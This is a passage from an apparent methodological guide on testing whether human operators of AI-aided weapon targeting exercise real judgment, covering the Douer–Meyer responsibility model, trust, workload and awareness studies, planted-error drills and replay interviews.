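A high refusal rate on its own is poor evidence of judgment. An operator might refuse because the truck is harmless, because they dislike the aid, because the aid was wrong ten minutes ago, or because nobody gets into trouble for refusing in a trial. The operator who refused one box in ten at random refused twice as many boxes as the operator in the worked example but stopped a third as many errors. A low refusal rate isn't necessarily bad, since the aid may rarely be wrong.

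Slow consent is ambiguous in a different way. An operator who takes six seconds instead of three may be examining the object on the truck, answering the radio or worrying about whether to press the button. As with workload ratings, comparing the same operator's times for easy and difficult cases is more useful. An operator who takes about three seconds when the object is clearly a gun and six when it might be a pipe is probably looking at it, while one who takes three seconds for both may not be. But an operator who slows down and still consents when the object is a pipe has noticed the difficulty without resolving it.

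The information an operator opens before approving the aid's recommendation shows what they could have used. If they approved before opening the map of friendly patrols, the map didn't inform that decision, but opening it first doesn't show that they used it. Cross-checking is somewhat better evidence, because the operator looked for something that could contradict the aid. However, checking can become a habit, and an operator who zooms in before every approval may stop paying attention to what they see.

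An operator who changes an answer to match the aid may be right to do so, for example if the aid prompted a second look and the operator saw that a supposed pipe was a gun. Testers should therefore separate changes that correct an error from changes that introduce one. It also helps to know whether the operator looked at the truck again between the two answers. An operator who changes from "harmless" to "hostile" without another look has probably just accepted the aid's answer.

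The strongest behavioural sign of judgment is refusing wrong recommendations while approving matching right ones. Someone who approves everything, refuses everything or refuses at random can't do this reliably. Even the operator in the worked example shows some judgment. Three of their five refusals were among the ten wrong recommendations, and an operator who refused five boxes at random would do that well less than 1% of the time. Ten wrong recommendations can be enough to show that an operator sometimes distinguishes them from right ones, but are far too few to show how often.

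Selective refusal comes close to showing that the operator would have decided differently if the facts had been different, but it doesn't show which facts they used. They may have responded to a low confidence figure or a sign that the video had been edited. After a random sample of approvals and refusals, testers should ask the operator what they saw and check the answer against the recording. If the operator looked at the pipe before refusing and says "that isn't a gun", that is much better evidence than the refusal alone.

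Operators may also stop checking once the trial is over. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes repeating the test during normal work by inserting mistakes that appear to come from the AI and seeing whether people catch them. In its hypothetical military example, leaders would change procedures if many operators made the same errors. For a weapon, the drill would have to be run in a simulator or with the weapon disconnected, because an operator who failed it would otherwise approve a real strike.

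## Calculating how much the operator changed the outcome

An office that says a human decided to fire is partly claiming that the human affected the outcome. Refusals, reversals and approval times each give some evidence of this, but none of them shows how much of the outcome came from the operator and how much from the aid. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a single measure of this called causal responsibility, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from the human and not from the aid. An operator with little causal responsibility can still be legally to blame or have the job of supervising the weapon.

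### Entropy and the human share

The model is based on entropy, a measure of how hard an outcome is to guess. If an operator engages half of all vehicles, the next decision is as hard to guess as a coin toss for someone who knows nothing else, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the operator engages 95 vehicles in 100, "engage" is nearly always the right guess, and the entropy is about 0.29 bits. If the operator engages every vehicle, the entropy is 0. For a yes-or-no action with probability *p*, the formula is −[*p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)].

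The human share is H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z), where Z is the action and Y is the aid's output. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about whether the operator will engage. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the aid's output.

Suppose the aid labels 100 of 200 vehicles "target". The operator engages 95 of those and 5 of the others.

- The operator engages 100 of the 200 vehicles, so H(Z) is 1 bit.
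- Among vehicles labelled "target", the operator engages 95%, which leaves 0.29 bits.
- Among the others, the operator engages 5%, which also leaves 0.29 bits.
- The average is 0.29, and 0.29 ÷ 1 = 0.29.

An operator who copies the aid every time has a share of 0, because the aid's label fully determines the action. The operator in the example departs from the aid in only 5% of cases but has a share of 0.29, because the first few departures add a lot of uncertainty about the action. This also makes the estimate imprecise, so with ten departures in 200 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.44.

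A trial needs cases in which the aid advises against engaging. If operators see only red boxes, the aid's output never varies, so knowing it removes no uncertainty, and anyone who refuses even one box scores 1. The share also depends on the mix of cases. If the aid labels only 20 of 200 vehicles "target", and the operator again follows it 95% of the time, the share rises from 0.29 to 0.49. Shares are therefore comparable only between trials with a similar mix.

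### What the model predicts for weapons

Testers can calculate the share from recorded decisions, as in the example. Douer and Meyer also predict what it would be for an ideal operator of a weapon that detects, classifies and engages targets but needs human consent. For this they use signal detection theory and make several assumptions:

- Every object is either a target or not, and the evidence is ambiguous.
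- The human and the aid rely on unrelated evidence, such as a visual image and an electromagnetic signature.
- Both put the same value on each kind of success and mistake.
- The operator knows how accurate the aid is and makes the best possible use of its output.
- Nobody learns or tires, and time pressure has no effect.

In the paper's main example, one object in five is a target. When the aid's sensitivity (its ability to tell targets from non-targets) is more than twice the human's, the human share is below 20%. The share is close to 0 when the aid's sensitivity is more than three times the human's, and close to 100% when it is less than a third of the human's. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40% to 60% when both are accurate and 60% to 80% when both are poor. These figures come from the accepted manuscript, which the journal published in April 2020.

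The human share rises when the operator and the aid's designers disagree about how bad each mistake is. With an aid three times as sensitive as the human, the share is below 10% when the operator and designers agree, but between 40% and 50% when their thresholds for calling something a target differ more than tenfold. An operator who considers wrongful strikes far worse than the designers did should overrule even a very accurate aid fairly often.

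Douer and Meyer also find that a weapon that needs the operator's consent to fire can give the same human share as one that fires unless the operator vetoes it. This follows from their assumptions, because the ideal operator considers the evidence and chooses in both cases. The only difference is whether the choice requires pressing a button.

Real operators don't always respond in time. Suppose an operator at a console with an eight-second limit copies the aid but is distracted during 10 of its 100 "target" labels. If the weapon needs consent to fire, those ten vehicles escape and the human share is 0.24, purely because of inattention. If the operator only has a veto, the weapon fires at all 100 and the share is 0.

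### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions with students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors who had to judge whether a rectangle came from a set of longer rectangles (defective items) or shorter ones (intact items). The sets overlapped, so students couldn't always tell from length alone. A red or green square showed a classification system's verdict. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

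In the first experiment, 60 students each used a poor system and a good one. Half the students had rectangles that were harder to tell apart. In the second experiment, all 30 students had the harder rectangles and used two equally sensitive systems. One system had a threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other was so cautious that it flagged nearly every defective item but also 65% of the intact ones. Students did 100 trials with each system, and the researchers analysed the last 50.

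| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1.0 (second experiment) | 2.3, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1.0 (second experiment) | 2.3, very cautious threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

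Across the six rows, the predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, despite a large error for students who were poor at the task and had a good system with a suitable threshold. Their predicted share was 12%, but their measured shares were 46% and 43%. In the first experiment, their average thresholds imply that they overruled the system in about 10% of trials, compared with about 1.5% for an ideal student.

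Their extra influence made the results worse. These students had a sensitivity of 2.0 with the system's help, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the system. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. If weapon operators were required to have at least a 40% share, these students would have qualified but an ideal operator would not.

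Felt responsibility closely followed the measured share, with a correlation of 0.94 between the six averages. However, two of the three questions used to measure it were about how far students had used or relied on the system, and the third was about whether they could have done as well without it. Students were estimating their contribution, which isn't quite the same as feeling answerable for the result. Their opinion of the system also affected these ratings more than their measured share did.

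The task was also much simpler than operating a weapon, and students found out immediately whether they were right. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes (2019)*, an early attempt to apply the model to real work, covered only a simple form of automation and one type of failure.

The formula in the 2019 paper has a misprint that testers should correct before using it. The numerator should be H(X,Y) − H(Y), the joint entropy of the action and the aid's output minus the entropy of the aid's output. The paper instead subtracts H(X), the entropy of the action. This makes no difference when the two entropies are equal, as in the example with 100 "target" labels in 200 cases, but it can change the result considerably when they differ.

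### Single events and changing situations

A share based on entropy has to be calculated from many decisions, so it can't describe the one engagement under inquiry. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two further measures for a single past event.

The first measure estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. In Douer and Meyer's example, a signal is present in 20% of cases. An alert system reports a signal, which alone would make the probability of a signal 72%. The human's observation alone would make it 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, much closer to the human's figure than to the system's. From these distances, they calculate a human share of 79%.

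The other measure is how reasonable the action was, given the information available. In the example, the human rejects the alert, but there is a signal. With an 8% chance of a signal and the payoffs Douer and Meyer assume, rejecting has an expected value of 7.6 and accepting has one of −8.4. Rejecting therefore gets the full score of 1 despite the bad outcome, which is a sensible way to treat an unlucky operator.

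Both measures describe what an ideal person would have done with the evidence. If the operator in that case had pressed "reject" without looking at anything, the scores would be the same as long as an investigator assumed they had seen the contrary evidence. In a weapon trial, it would also be hard to put a number on how strongly a few seconds of video suggested a gun.

The reasonableness score also has the problem that it depends on the units of the payoffs. In one near-tie that Douer and Meyer describe, the slightly worse option scores 78%. Multiplying every payoff by ten would lower that score to below 10%, although the decision would be the same. Testers could avoid this by reporting the two expected values themselves.

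*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) extends the approach to situations that change while someone is deciding. Saad and Meyer find that an aid must be highly sensitive to influence people much, but even a very good aid is unlikely to sway a person who is also good at the task. The person's causal responsibility can therefore change sharply if fatigue reduces their ability, which Saad and Meyer call a "Responsibility Cliff".

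The student experiments give a rough idea of the drop. With the good system, the predicted share falls from 47% to 12% when the human's sensitivity falls from 2.3 to 1.0. The measured share fell only from 60% to 46%, because the weaker students didn't defer as much as they should have. A tired operator might likewise keep overruling the aid while becoming worse at knowing when to do so. Testers should calculate the share and count the planted errors operators catch, separately for the start and end of a long shift.

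### A coin toss and a perfect aid

An operator who decides by coin toss for every vehicle scores 1, the highest possible human share, without considering any facts about the road. Knowing the aid's label doesn't help predict the toss, so all the uncertainty about the operator's decision remains.

An operator who examines every vehicle, applies the rules and agrees with an aid that is right every time scores 0, just like one who copies the aid without looking. The careful operator would have refused if the aid had been wrong, but it never was, so nothing in the record distinguishes the two.

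In the table below, the aid labels 100 of 200 vehicles "target". Except in the last row, 10 of those labels are wrong, and none of the 100 vehicles it labels harmless is a lawful target.

| Operator | Engages, of 100 labelled "target" | Engages, of 100 labelled harmless | Human share | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the aid | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Refuses the ten wrong labels | 90 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
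| Misses ten at random through distraction | 90 | 0 | 0.24 | 9 on average |
| Tosses a coin | 50 on average | 50 on average | 1 | 55 on average |
| Always does the opposite of the aid | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Checks every vehicle and agrees with a perfect aid | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best operator and the distracted one have the same share because the formula doesn't include whether a decision was right. Someone who always does the opposite of what the aid recommends scores 0 because their actions are perfectly predictable from its output.

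The share can also understate how much an operator contributes. Suppose an operator never sees the aid's output and judges every vehicle alone. If each is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent and half the vehicles are targets, the operator and the aid agree in 90.5% of cases. The operator's share is then about 0.45, although the aid had no effect on any decision. The two agree because both are usually right, but the formula attributes to the aid any part of the operator's decisions that could be predicted from the aid's output.

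The human share measures influence in a narrow sense, as how much the operator added to what the aid's output would already predict. If the share is well above 0, operators didn't simply copy the aid, but they may not have had good reasons for departing from it. Operators with a share of 0 may still have checked the aid's output.

To tell whether the operators' influence was useful, testers need to know how accurately operators responded to planted errors and to matching cases in which the aid was right. Planted errors would also show whether an operator checks a perfect aid's work or copies it. The team should also calculate the share for the normal mix of cases, because adding errors raises the share of any operator who catches them. Testers still need the operators' reasons for their decisions. If operators had a share of 0.24, refused all ten wrong labels and accurately explained a random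 sample of their decisions, there would be a good case that they were using their own judgement.

### Whether keeping a human in the loop is misleading

Douer and Meyer conclude from their model that simplistic demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile", because someone with an important role may contribute almost nothing to the outcome. In their 2019 paper, they borrow the example of an operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. This operator has a share of 0 despite authorising every shot.

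Douer and Meyer are also concerned that an operator who could hardly have affected a strike may carry the legal and moral responsibility when it goes wrong. Researchers have compared this role to a car's crumple zone. As aids improve, Douer and Meyer expect a choice between letting weapons operate without people and accepting worse performance to keep people involved. They say they recommend neither.

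Defenders of human control could accept the isolated-room example but object to its conclusion, because a very small share can be very valuable when the aid's errors are rare. Suppose the aid labels 500 of 1,000 vehicles "target" and is wrong about five of them. An operator who refuses exactly those five has a share of only 0.04 but prevents every wrongful strike. This is a good reason not to use the word "futile". But an operator who refuses five of the 500 at random also scores 0.04 and probably prevents none, so defenders who make this argument need evidence that operators catch the rare errors.

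In the model, an ideal operator's share rises when the aid's threshold doesn't match the operator's values, so a human can be a safeguard against an aid whose designers cared too little about wrongful strikes. The share also depends on whether the operator has information that the aid lacks. Someone who can hear a patrol on the radio, or who has watched the truck load up at a farm, can contribute even if the aid is better at recognising guns. Douer and Meyer agree that people matter most when they make such a contribution. Designers may therefore do better to give operators independent information than to remove them.

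The formula also leaves out decisions people make before the aid produces its output. For example, an operator's settings for a ship's close-in weapon affect every engagement, but the formula attributes their effect to the aid. A low operator share at the moment of firing is therefore weak evidence against an office that relies on people's earlier judgment. It is much stronger evidence against an office that relies on the operator's approval, unless the aid was almost always right.

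People may value an operator's power to refuse even if nobody needs to use it. If the aid never made a mistake, the human share would be 0, but a commander might still want someone who could stop the weapon if the situation changed. Douer and Meyer's model assumes stable conditions, so it can't show how useful that person would be in an unfamiliar emergency. The person might not cope, and a trial could test this by changing the situation without warning after a long run of routine cases.

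### Feeling in control

Operators' influence on an outcome may differ from how responsible they feel for it. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, studied feelings of responsibility in 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets played drone operators who saw a grid showing groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two-thirds of trials, one enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies would die. If they attacked, nearby allies might die instead. In the hardest trials, an attack put 10, 20 or 30 allies at a 10% to 50% risk of death.

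Each cadet worked with three levels of assistance. At the lowest level, the display marked only the area where allies were at risk. The middle level added a scale showing how great the risk was, and the highest added a recommendation to attack or not. After each level, cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average fell from 84 to 72 and then to 59.

The researchers also indirectly measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing things to happen through one's own actions. People tend to perceive the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is, which is called intentional binding. After confirming each decision, cadets heard a tone and estimated the delay before it. The level of assistance made no significant difference to their estimates, although cadets had reported feeling less responsible. The estimates suggested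 a weaker sense of agency in the trials that put allies at risk, although the researchers had expected a stronger one.

The level of assistance had no significant effect on how often cadets attacked either. Attacking would minimise expected losses in seven of the 15 hard trials, with one tie. Cadets attacked in 54% of these trials, which is close to the rate that would minimise expected losses, so a good recommendation would not be expected to change the total much. Across all trials, cadets chose the option with the lowest expected losses 94% of the time with the least assistance, 93% with the risk scale and 96% with a recommendation. Only the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was significant.

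The recommendations always minimised expected losses, so the experiment couldn't show whether cadets who felt less responsible would also follow bad advice. It showed that a rating of responsibility can fall by 25 points while other measures hardly change. Cadets may have given lower ratings because they reasonably believed that a recommendation relieved them of some of the burden of the decision, or because they were willing to blame the machine.

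A weapon trial should therefore measure how responsible operators feel separately from the human share and from accuracy. An operator who copies every label may feel fully responsible because they pressed the button. Another may catch every error but feel like a minor part of a large system. *Bad, mad, and cooked (2022)* recommends using interview questions alongside measures of situation awareness, such as when the operator felt responsible and what affected that feeling. The answers could help designers find the stage where operators start to treat a decision as the machine's. Testers could then plant errors at that stage to see whether operators had also stopped checking.

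## Interpreting the measures together

An operator approves a strike on a truck, but the strike hits the minibus behind it. One evaluator writes that the operator lost situation awareness, another that the operator was overloaded, and a third that the operator trusted the aid too much. These could be rival explanations, each with its own remedy, or three names for the same mistake. In the second case, measuring situation awareness, workload and trust would tell the team little more than counting mistakes would.

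### Whether the three concepts explain anything

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that human factors research often explains failures by renaming them. Their main example was complacency, the idea that operators stop checking automation because they are too comfortable with it. Defenders of situation awareness, workload and trust took the criticism to apply to those concepts too.

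Dekker and Hollnagel argued that a folk model has three faults. It replaces one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into specific things that researchers can measure, nobody can prove it false, and people apply it to situations it was never meant for. The truck case illustrates the second fault. If an operator who hits the minibus must have lost awareness, and one who spares it must have had awareness, no result could count against the explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed focusing less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. At the truck console, that might mean recording when operators zoom in and which errors they approve, without scoring their awareness.

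Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support the concepts of situation awareness, workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure each one, and that awareness is distinct from workload, decision-making and performance. If so, an operator can have good awareness and still perform badly.

The criticism that these concepts are unfalsifiable is fair when an evaluator infers lost awareness from the mistaken strike itself. It is much weaker against a freeze probe, because the operator answers before anyone knows how the engagement would have ended, and the answer is right or wrong whatever the operator does next. A team can therefore avoid the worst of the problem by measuring each concept separately from the mistake it is supposed to explain.

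Dekker later objected that investigations and courts now accuse people of "losing situation awareness" as if this had caused an accident. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to him, argues that systems lose awareness, not individual people. Suppose the radio operator knew about the minibus, but the information never reached the person at the console who approved the strike. Retraining that person might not help. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) complain more broadly that the field treats people as components of a work system.

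Three kinds of evidence would help settle whether the concepts are distinct:

- Two measures of the same concept should agree with each other better than either agrees with measures of another concept. If SART, the awareness questionnaire, correlates at 0.1 with factual questions and at 0.5 with NASA-TLX, it is probably closer to a workload measure.
- A change to the console should affect the concepts differently, in ways that researchers predicted beforehand.
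- A score should predict planted errors better than a simpler record does. If knowing whether operators looked at the minibus predicts their decisions just as well as an awareness score, the score adds nothing.

### Experiments with several measures

Boyce, Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory tested whether a more informative display would improve awareness and trust (*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, 2015). Forty-five college students monitored a simulated ground robot moving with a squad, with 15 students using each of three displays. The first display showed the current state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanics and communications. The second added zones of danger and safety, such as areas under shelling. The third also showed the robot's predicted state and how uncertain the information was.

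| Measure | Status only | Plus zones | Plus predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness questions that all groups could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Trust before (adapted Jian scale, out of 77) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

Awareness scores differed significantly between groups when the researchers analysed four questions together, but no single question showed a clear difference, and average scores didn't rise with more information. Workload didn't differ significantly. Trust rose only in the group shown zones, which ended almost level with the group shown predictions, whose trust had started higher. A second trust questionnaire showed no such change, so the two measures support different conclusions about whether the display affected trust.

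Asking the students which parts of the display were useful revealed more than the scores did. Of the 15 students with the fullest display, 12 named the basic status icon and none named the predictions or the uncertainty markings. The extra information may have added little workload because the students ignored it. A team that saw only the workload scores could have concluded that operators can take in predictions with almost no extra workload.

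The US Army's aeromedical laboratory found larger effects. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 Army aviators do four ten-minute sessions of a desktop simulation with tracking, system-monitoring, radio and resource-management tasks. An automated assistant with a target reliability of 80% to 85% could take over individual tasks. In two sessions it only suggested taking over and the aviator decided, while in the other two it took tasks and gave them back by itself. The researchers also varied whether a panel showed the assistant's estimate of the aviator's workload and its thresholds for stepping in.

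The table averages the results over sessions with and without the panel.

| Measure | Assistant decided | Aviator decided | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (0–100) | 61.6 | 60.8 | No |
| SART, understanding (1–7) | 4.4 | 4.3 | No |
| TOAST, performance (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.2 | No |
| SAGAT, perception (0–100) | 64 | 56 | Yes |
| SAGAT, comprehension (0–100) | 64 | 84 | Yes |
| Radio task score (0–100) | 44 | 69 | Yes |
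| Viewing time on the resource task while automated | 26% | 13% | Yes |

None of the three questionnaires, which cover workload, awareness and trust, detected the change, but the factual questions, task scores and eye movements did. Whether a measure detected the change therefore depended more on its method than on the concept it measured, which gives some support to Dekker and Hollnagel's advice to concentrate on performance. However, SAGAT also measures a mental state, and it did detect the change. Its comprehension score rose by 20 points while its perception score fell by 8, so the comprehension score did not simply track awareness in general.

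In their eye-tracking analysis, Vogl and colleagues treated frequent glances back at the resource task as a sign of good awareness, but time spent watching it while it was automated as a sign of low trust. The same glance could therefore raise an aviator's awareness score and lower their trust score. Aviators who watched less might have had well-founded confidence in the assistant, or they might have stopped checking it even though it was wrong about one time in five. To distinguish the two, the researchers would have needed to vary the assistant's reliability and see whether aviators watched the less reliable version more.

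### When behaviour improves and trust ratings don't

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) compared a good aid with a poor one. Online participants, 90 in each of two experiments, decided whether to land a probe on Mars with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right every time in one experiment and 60% of the time in the other. Some participants first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the weather and the probe's angle of entry, and some of these participants also had to answer questions about that information. Others went straight to charts of the proposed landing.

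In the experiment with the poor AI, background information didn't significantly change how often people's final decisions agreed with the AI overall. It did significantly reduce agreement when the AI was wrong, which fell towards 40% as people had more information. Mental demand and effort rose, but ratings of trust in the AI's abilities didn't change significantly. A team that relied on the trust ratings or on overall agreement would have missed the improvement.

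Better awareness may not have caused this improvement. The AI failed in particular weather conditions, so only people with the background information could see what was going wrong. Before they judged the landing, they also learned the AI's verdict on whether conditions were safe, which was always correct. For a weapon trial, the safer conclusion is that independent information can help operators reject bad advice.

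Comparing how often people agree with an AI to how often the AI is right is a poor substitute for checking what those people knew. Srivastava and colleagues measured "shared situation awareness" by how often people's own judgments matched the AI's, and treated 60% agreement as ideal when the AI was right 60% of the time. If the AI makes six right and four wrong recommendations, someone who agrees with three of each reaches 60% agreement but makes only four correct decisions out of ten.

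*Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness Using Unobtrusive Measures* (Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary actions could replace questionnaires. At the University of Colorado Boulder, 15 people each did 12 simulated spacecraft dockings. They kept a space station centred on a screen, responded to a light, called out distances and fuel levels, and finally chose a voltage with the help of a recommendation that was right three times in four. The researchers used the time people took to choose the voltage as a sign of trust, their response to the light as a sign of spare capacity, and their callouts as a sign of awareness.

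All three signs pointed in the expected direction, but weakly. Decision time accounted for 8% of the variation in trust ratings, and callouts for 6% of the variation in awareness ratings. Neither helped much to predict the ratings of a person the statistical model hadn't seen. With information about the task and each person's background added, the model accounted for 48% of the variation in a new person's trust ratings. For awareness ratings, it accounted for 51% with task information alone, but only 23% when personal background was added.

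Kintz and colleagues measured awareness with the SART questionnaire, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Even a perfect model of this type would only predict the questionnaire ratings, so it would give a high rating to an operator who confidently missed the minibus. Smith and colleagues later tried to predict answers to factual questions, which are a better target.

The participants followed 10 of the 45 wrong recommendations and never rejected a right one. An office that wants to know whether people can catch a bad recommendation will find these counts more useful than an estimate of how much trust the participants would have reported.

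### Perceived control in a driving simulator

The most direct recent attempt to link behaviour with meaningful human control is a driving study. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road while the car held its speed and helped to steer. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect one motorcycle, gave no warning, and would have hit it unless the driver intervened. Another motorcycle on the same road posed no danger.

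Each driver did four trials with each of two steering modes. In shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel. In traded control, the automation stopped applying force when the driver pushed hard enough, then gradually resumed. After each trial, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how sufficient their control had been, how well they and the car had understood each other and worked together, and how responsible, safe and trusting they had felt. The researchers based most of these questions on earlier work about what meaningful human control requires. They also recorded reaction times, steering forces and how close the car came to the motorcycle.

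Before the analysis, George and colleagues specified 15 links they expected between ratings and behaviour. They confirmed only one, that drivers felt less understood when they and the automation pushed against each other. Another link was significant, but in the opposite direction to the one they expected. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported having *more* control. If no links existed, 15 tests would produce an average of 0.75 significant results by chance. The confirmed link remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, but the link with slow reactions doesn't.

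The link between slower reactions and feeling more in control is still worrying enough to test again. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which makes the driver's contribution more noticeable. Feeling in control may also have made drivers less alert, but this doesn't fit the comparison between modes, because drivers in shared control felt more in control and also reacted faster. A weapon operator who cancels a strike at the last second might similarly feel in control even though the delay nearly caused a death.

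Drivers' ratings of how well the car understood them also need careful interpretation, because the car followed a fixed path and never adapted to anyone. Light resistance on the wheel was probably enough to make drivers feel understood. Operators may likewise feel that a weapon reasons as they do because its labels usually match their own opinions.

A weapon trial could borrow the practice of writing down which behaviour should go with each rating. For example, the team might predict that operators who refuse more of the planted errors will rate their control higher. If the results don't match the prediction, the team shouldn't use the ratings to support a claim about control. The team could also copy the driving study's paired questions, which asked drivers to describe situations where they had enough control and situations where they didn't.

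A weapon trial would need to change other parts of the design. Drivers who meet a failure in every automated trial soon learn to expect one, so a weapon trial should make failures rarer. Most of the steering measures were averages over a whole trial of about 103 seconds, which could easily hide the few seconds that mattered. The researchers left out measures of situation awareness and workload to spare the drivers more questions, so the results don't show whether a driver who felt in control knew where the motorcycle was.

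### Patterns and what would decide between readings

Averages for a whole trial can't show whether good conditions occurred in the same engagements. Suppose operators knew the must-know facts in 80% of engagements, had enough time in 80% and checked an independent source in 80%. All three could have been true in anywhere from 40% to 80% of engagements, or in 51% if they were unrelated. The team should therefore link the measures for each engagement where it can. If a freeze ends the engagement, nobody can observe the decision that would have followed, and the team may be able to report only a range.

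The table lists combinations of results that have more than one plausible reading.

| Pattern | Possible readings | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Good awareness, planted errors approved | Operators forgot the rule, ran out of time or didn't use what they knew | Ask what the rule is; run the same case without a time limit |
| Poor awareness, good decisions | The aid was right, or the questions covered irrelevant facts | Plant errors; ask only about must-know facts |
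| Low workload, fast consent | The cases were easy, or operators approved by reflex | Compare with hard cases that look easy at first glance |
| High workload, planted errors refused | Operators weighed the case carefully, or are coping with an effort they can't sustain | Repeat late in a long shift |
| Low trust, high reliance | Operators have no practical way to check the aid, or dislike it but think it is right in these cases | Give them more time and an independent source; ask for its error rate in each condition |
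| High trust, low reliance | Operators can see the answer themselves, or fear blame for following the aid | Make the video less clear; change who reviews their decisions |
| Low trust, good results | Operators use the aid cautiously, or do the work by hand | Log how often they use each automated function |
| Strong feeling of control, late refusals | Late corrections feel more significant, or confidence makes operators less alert | Compare ratings after early and late refusals of similar errors |

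The live-fire crews at Fort Carson are an example of low trust with good results. Most of their scores were qualifying, but they did many tasks by hand.

Operators can report low trust in an aid and still rely on it heavily when they have no real choice. Someone who watches six feeds and has eight seconds per engagement may approve a target box from the aid that they don't trust, because they can't examine it and don't want to let an armed truck reach a village. If the same operator checks carefully when watching one feed, the problem is the number of feeds, and telling them to trust the aid less would make no difference.

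The check matters because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. An evaluator who sees low workload and fast consent can call the operators skilled or complacent, depending on whether he or she likes the weapon. A check that could either support or contradict the explanation makes it falsifiable, a quality Dekker and Hollnagel found missing. The team should therefore use the test plan to prepare for the most likely patterns, and reserve time and fresh operators for the checks.

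### Replay interviews

Some reasons for a decision do not appear in the log. For example, an operator might approve a strike because a patrol leader said that morning that the road was closed to civilians. In a replay interview, the operator watches a recording of their own engagement and explains what they saw, thought and did.

The order of the interview affects how useful it is:

1. The operator gives an account from memory, before seeing anything.
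2. The interviewer plays the recording up to the decision and stops it there, without revealing what the weapon hit.
3. The interviewer asks open questions, such as "What were you paying attention to?" and "What did you expect to happen?"
4. The interviewer asks what would have made the operator decide differently.
5. The team compares the answers with the radio, screen and eye-tracking records.

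Dekker (2002) warns accident investigators against judging people in hindsight and urges them to work out why people's actions made sense at the time. Asking an operator "Why didn't you see the minibus?" reveals that there was a minibus and implies that missing it was a mistake. An interviewer can avoid both by asking "What was on the road?" instead.

The method's main weakness is that people can make up reasons afterwards and believe them. The replay can make this worse than in an ordinary interview, because an operator who approved on reflex may notice the gun for the first time in the recording and conclude that it was the reason. The Australian cadets' choices didn't clearly support their reports of how much labels had influenced them, which is a reason for caution.

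Testers can catch some invented reasons by checking what was visible before the decision. Suppose an operator approves 20 strikes on armed trucks and says in 18 of the interviews that a gun was the reason. If the recordings show the gun in view before the approval in only 12 of those 18 cases, the operator can't have seen it in time in the other six. Testers can design scenarios to include such cases, for instance by having the truck turn and expose the gun one second after most operators would have decided.

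Matched cases test whether the stated reason has any effect. If the same operator also approves seven of ten trucks carrying pipes, the gun probably mattered less than they think. If they refuse nine of the ten, their explanation is much more believable. Even then, it may describe how they usually decide rather than what happened in this engagement.

The team also needs to show that it interprets the answers consistently. In the driving study, two researchers independently judged whether each of 57 factors was present in drivers' written answers, and agreed on 38, or 67%. In all 38 cases, they agreed that the factor was present. As a result, one standard measure of agreement beyond chance was negative (−0.20), while another was 0.54. The researchers then discussed and resolved their differences. In a weapon trial, two scorers who don't know the outcome should judge each interview, and the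 team should publish how closely their judgments agreed before they discussed them. The reasons they look for should include some that operators are unlikely to give, so that the scorers can also agree that a reason is absent.

### Two operators with the same average

A program manager may want a single "human performance" score that combines these measures. In the invented example below, both operators would score 75.

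| Measure (0–100) | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Must-know questions answered correctly | 95 | 45 |
| Spare capacity (100 minus workload) | 85 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations refused | 25 | 95 |
| Right recommendations approved | 95 | 90 |
| Average | 75 | 75 |

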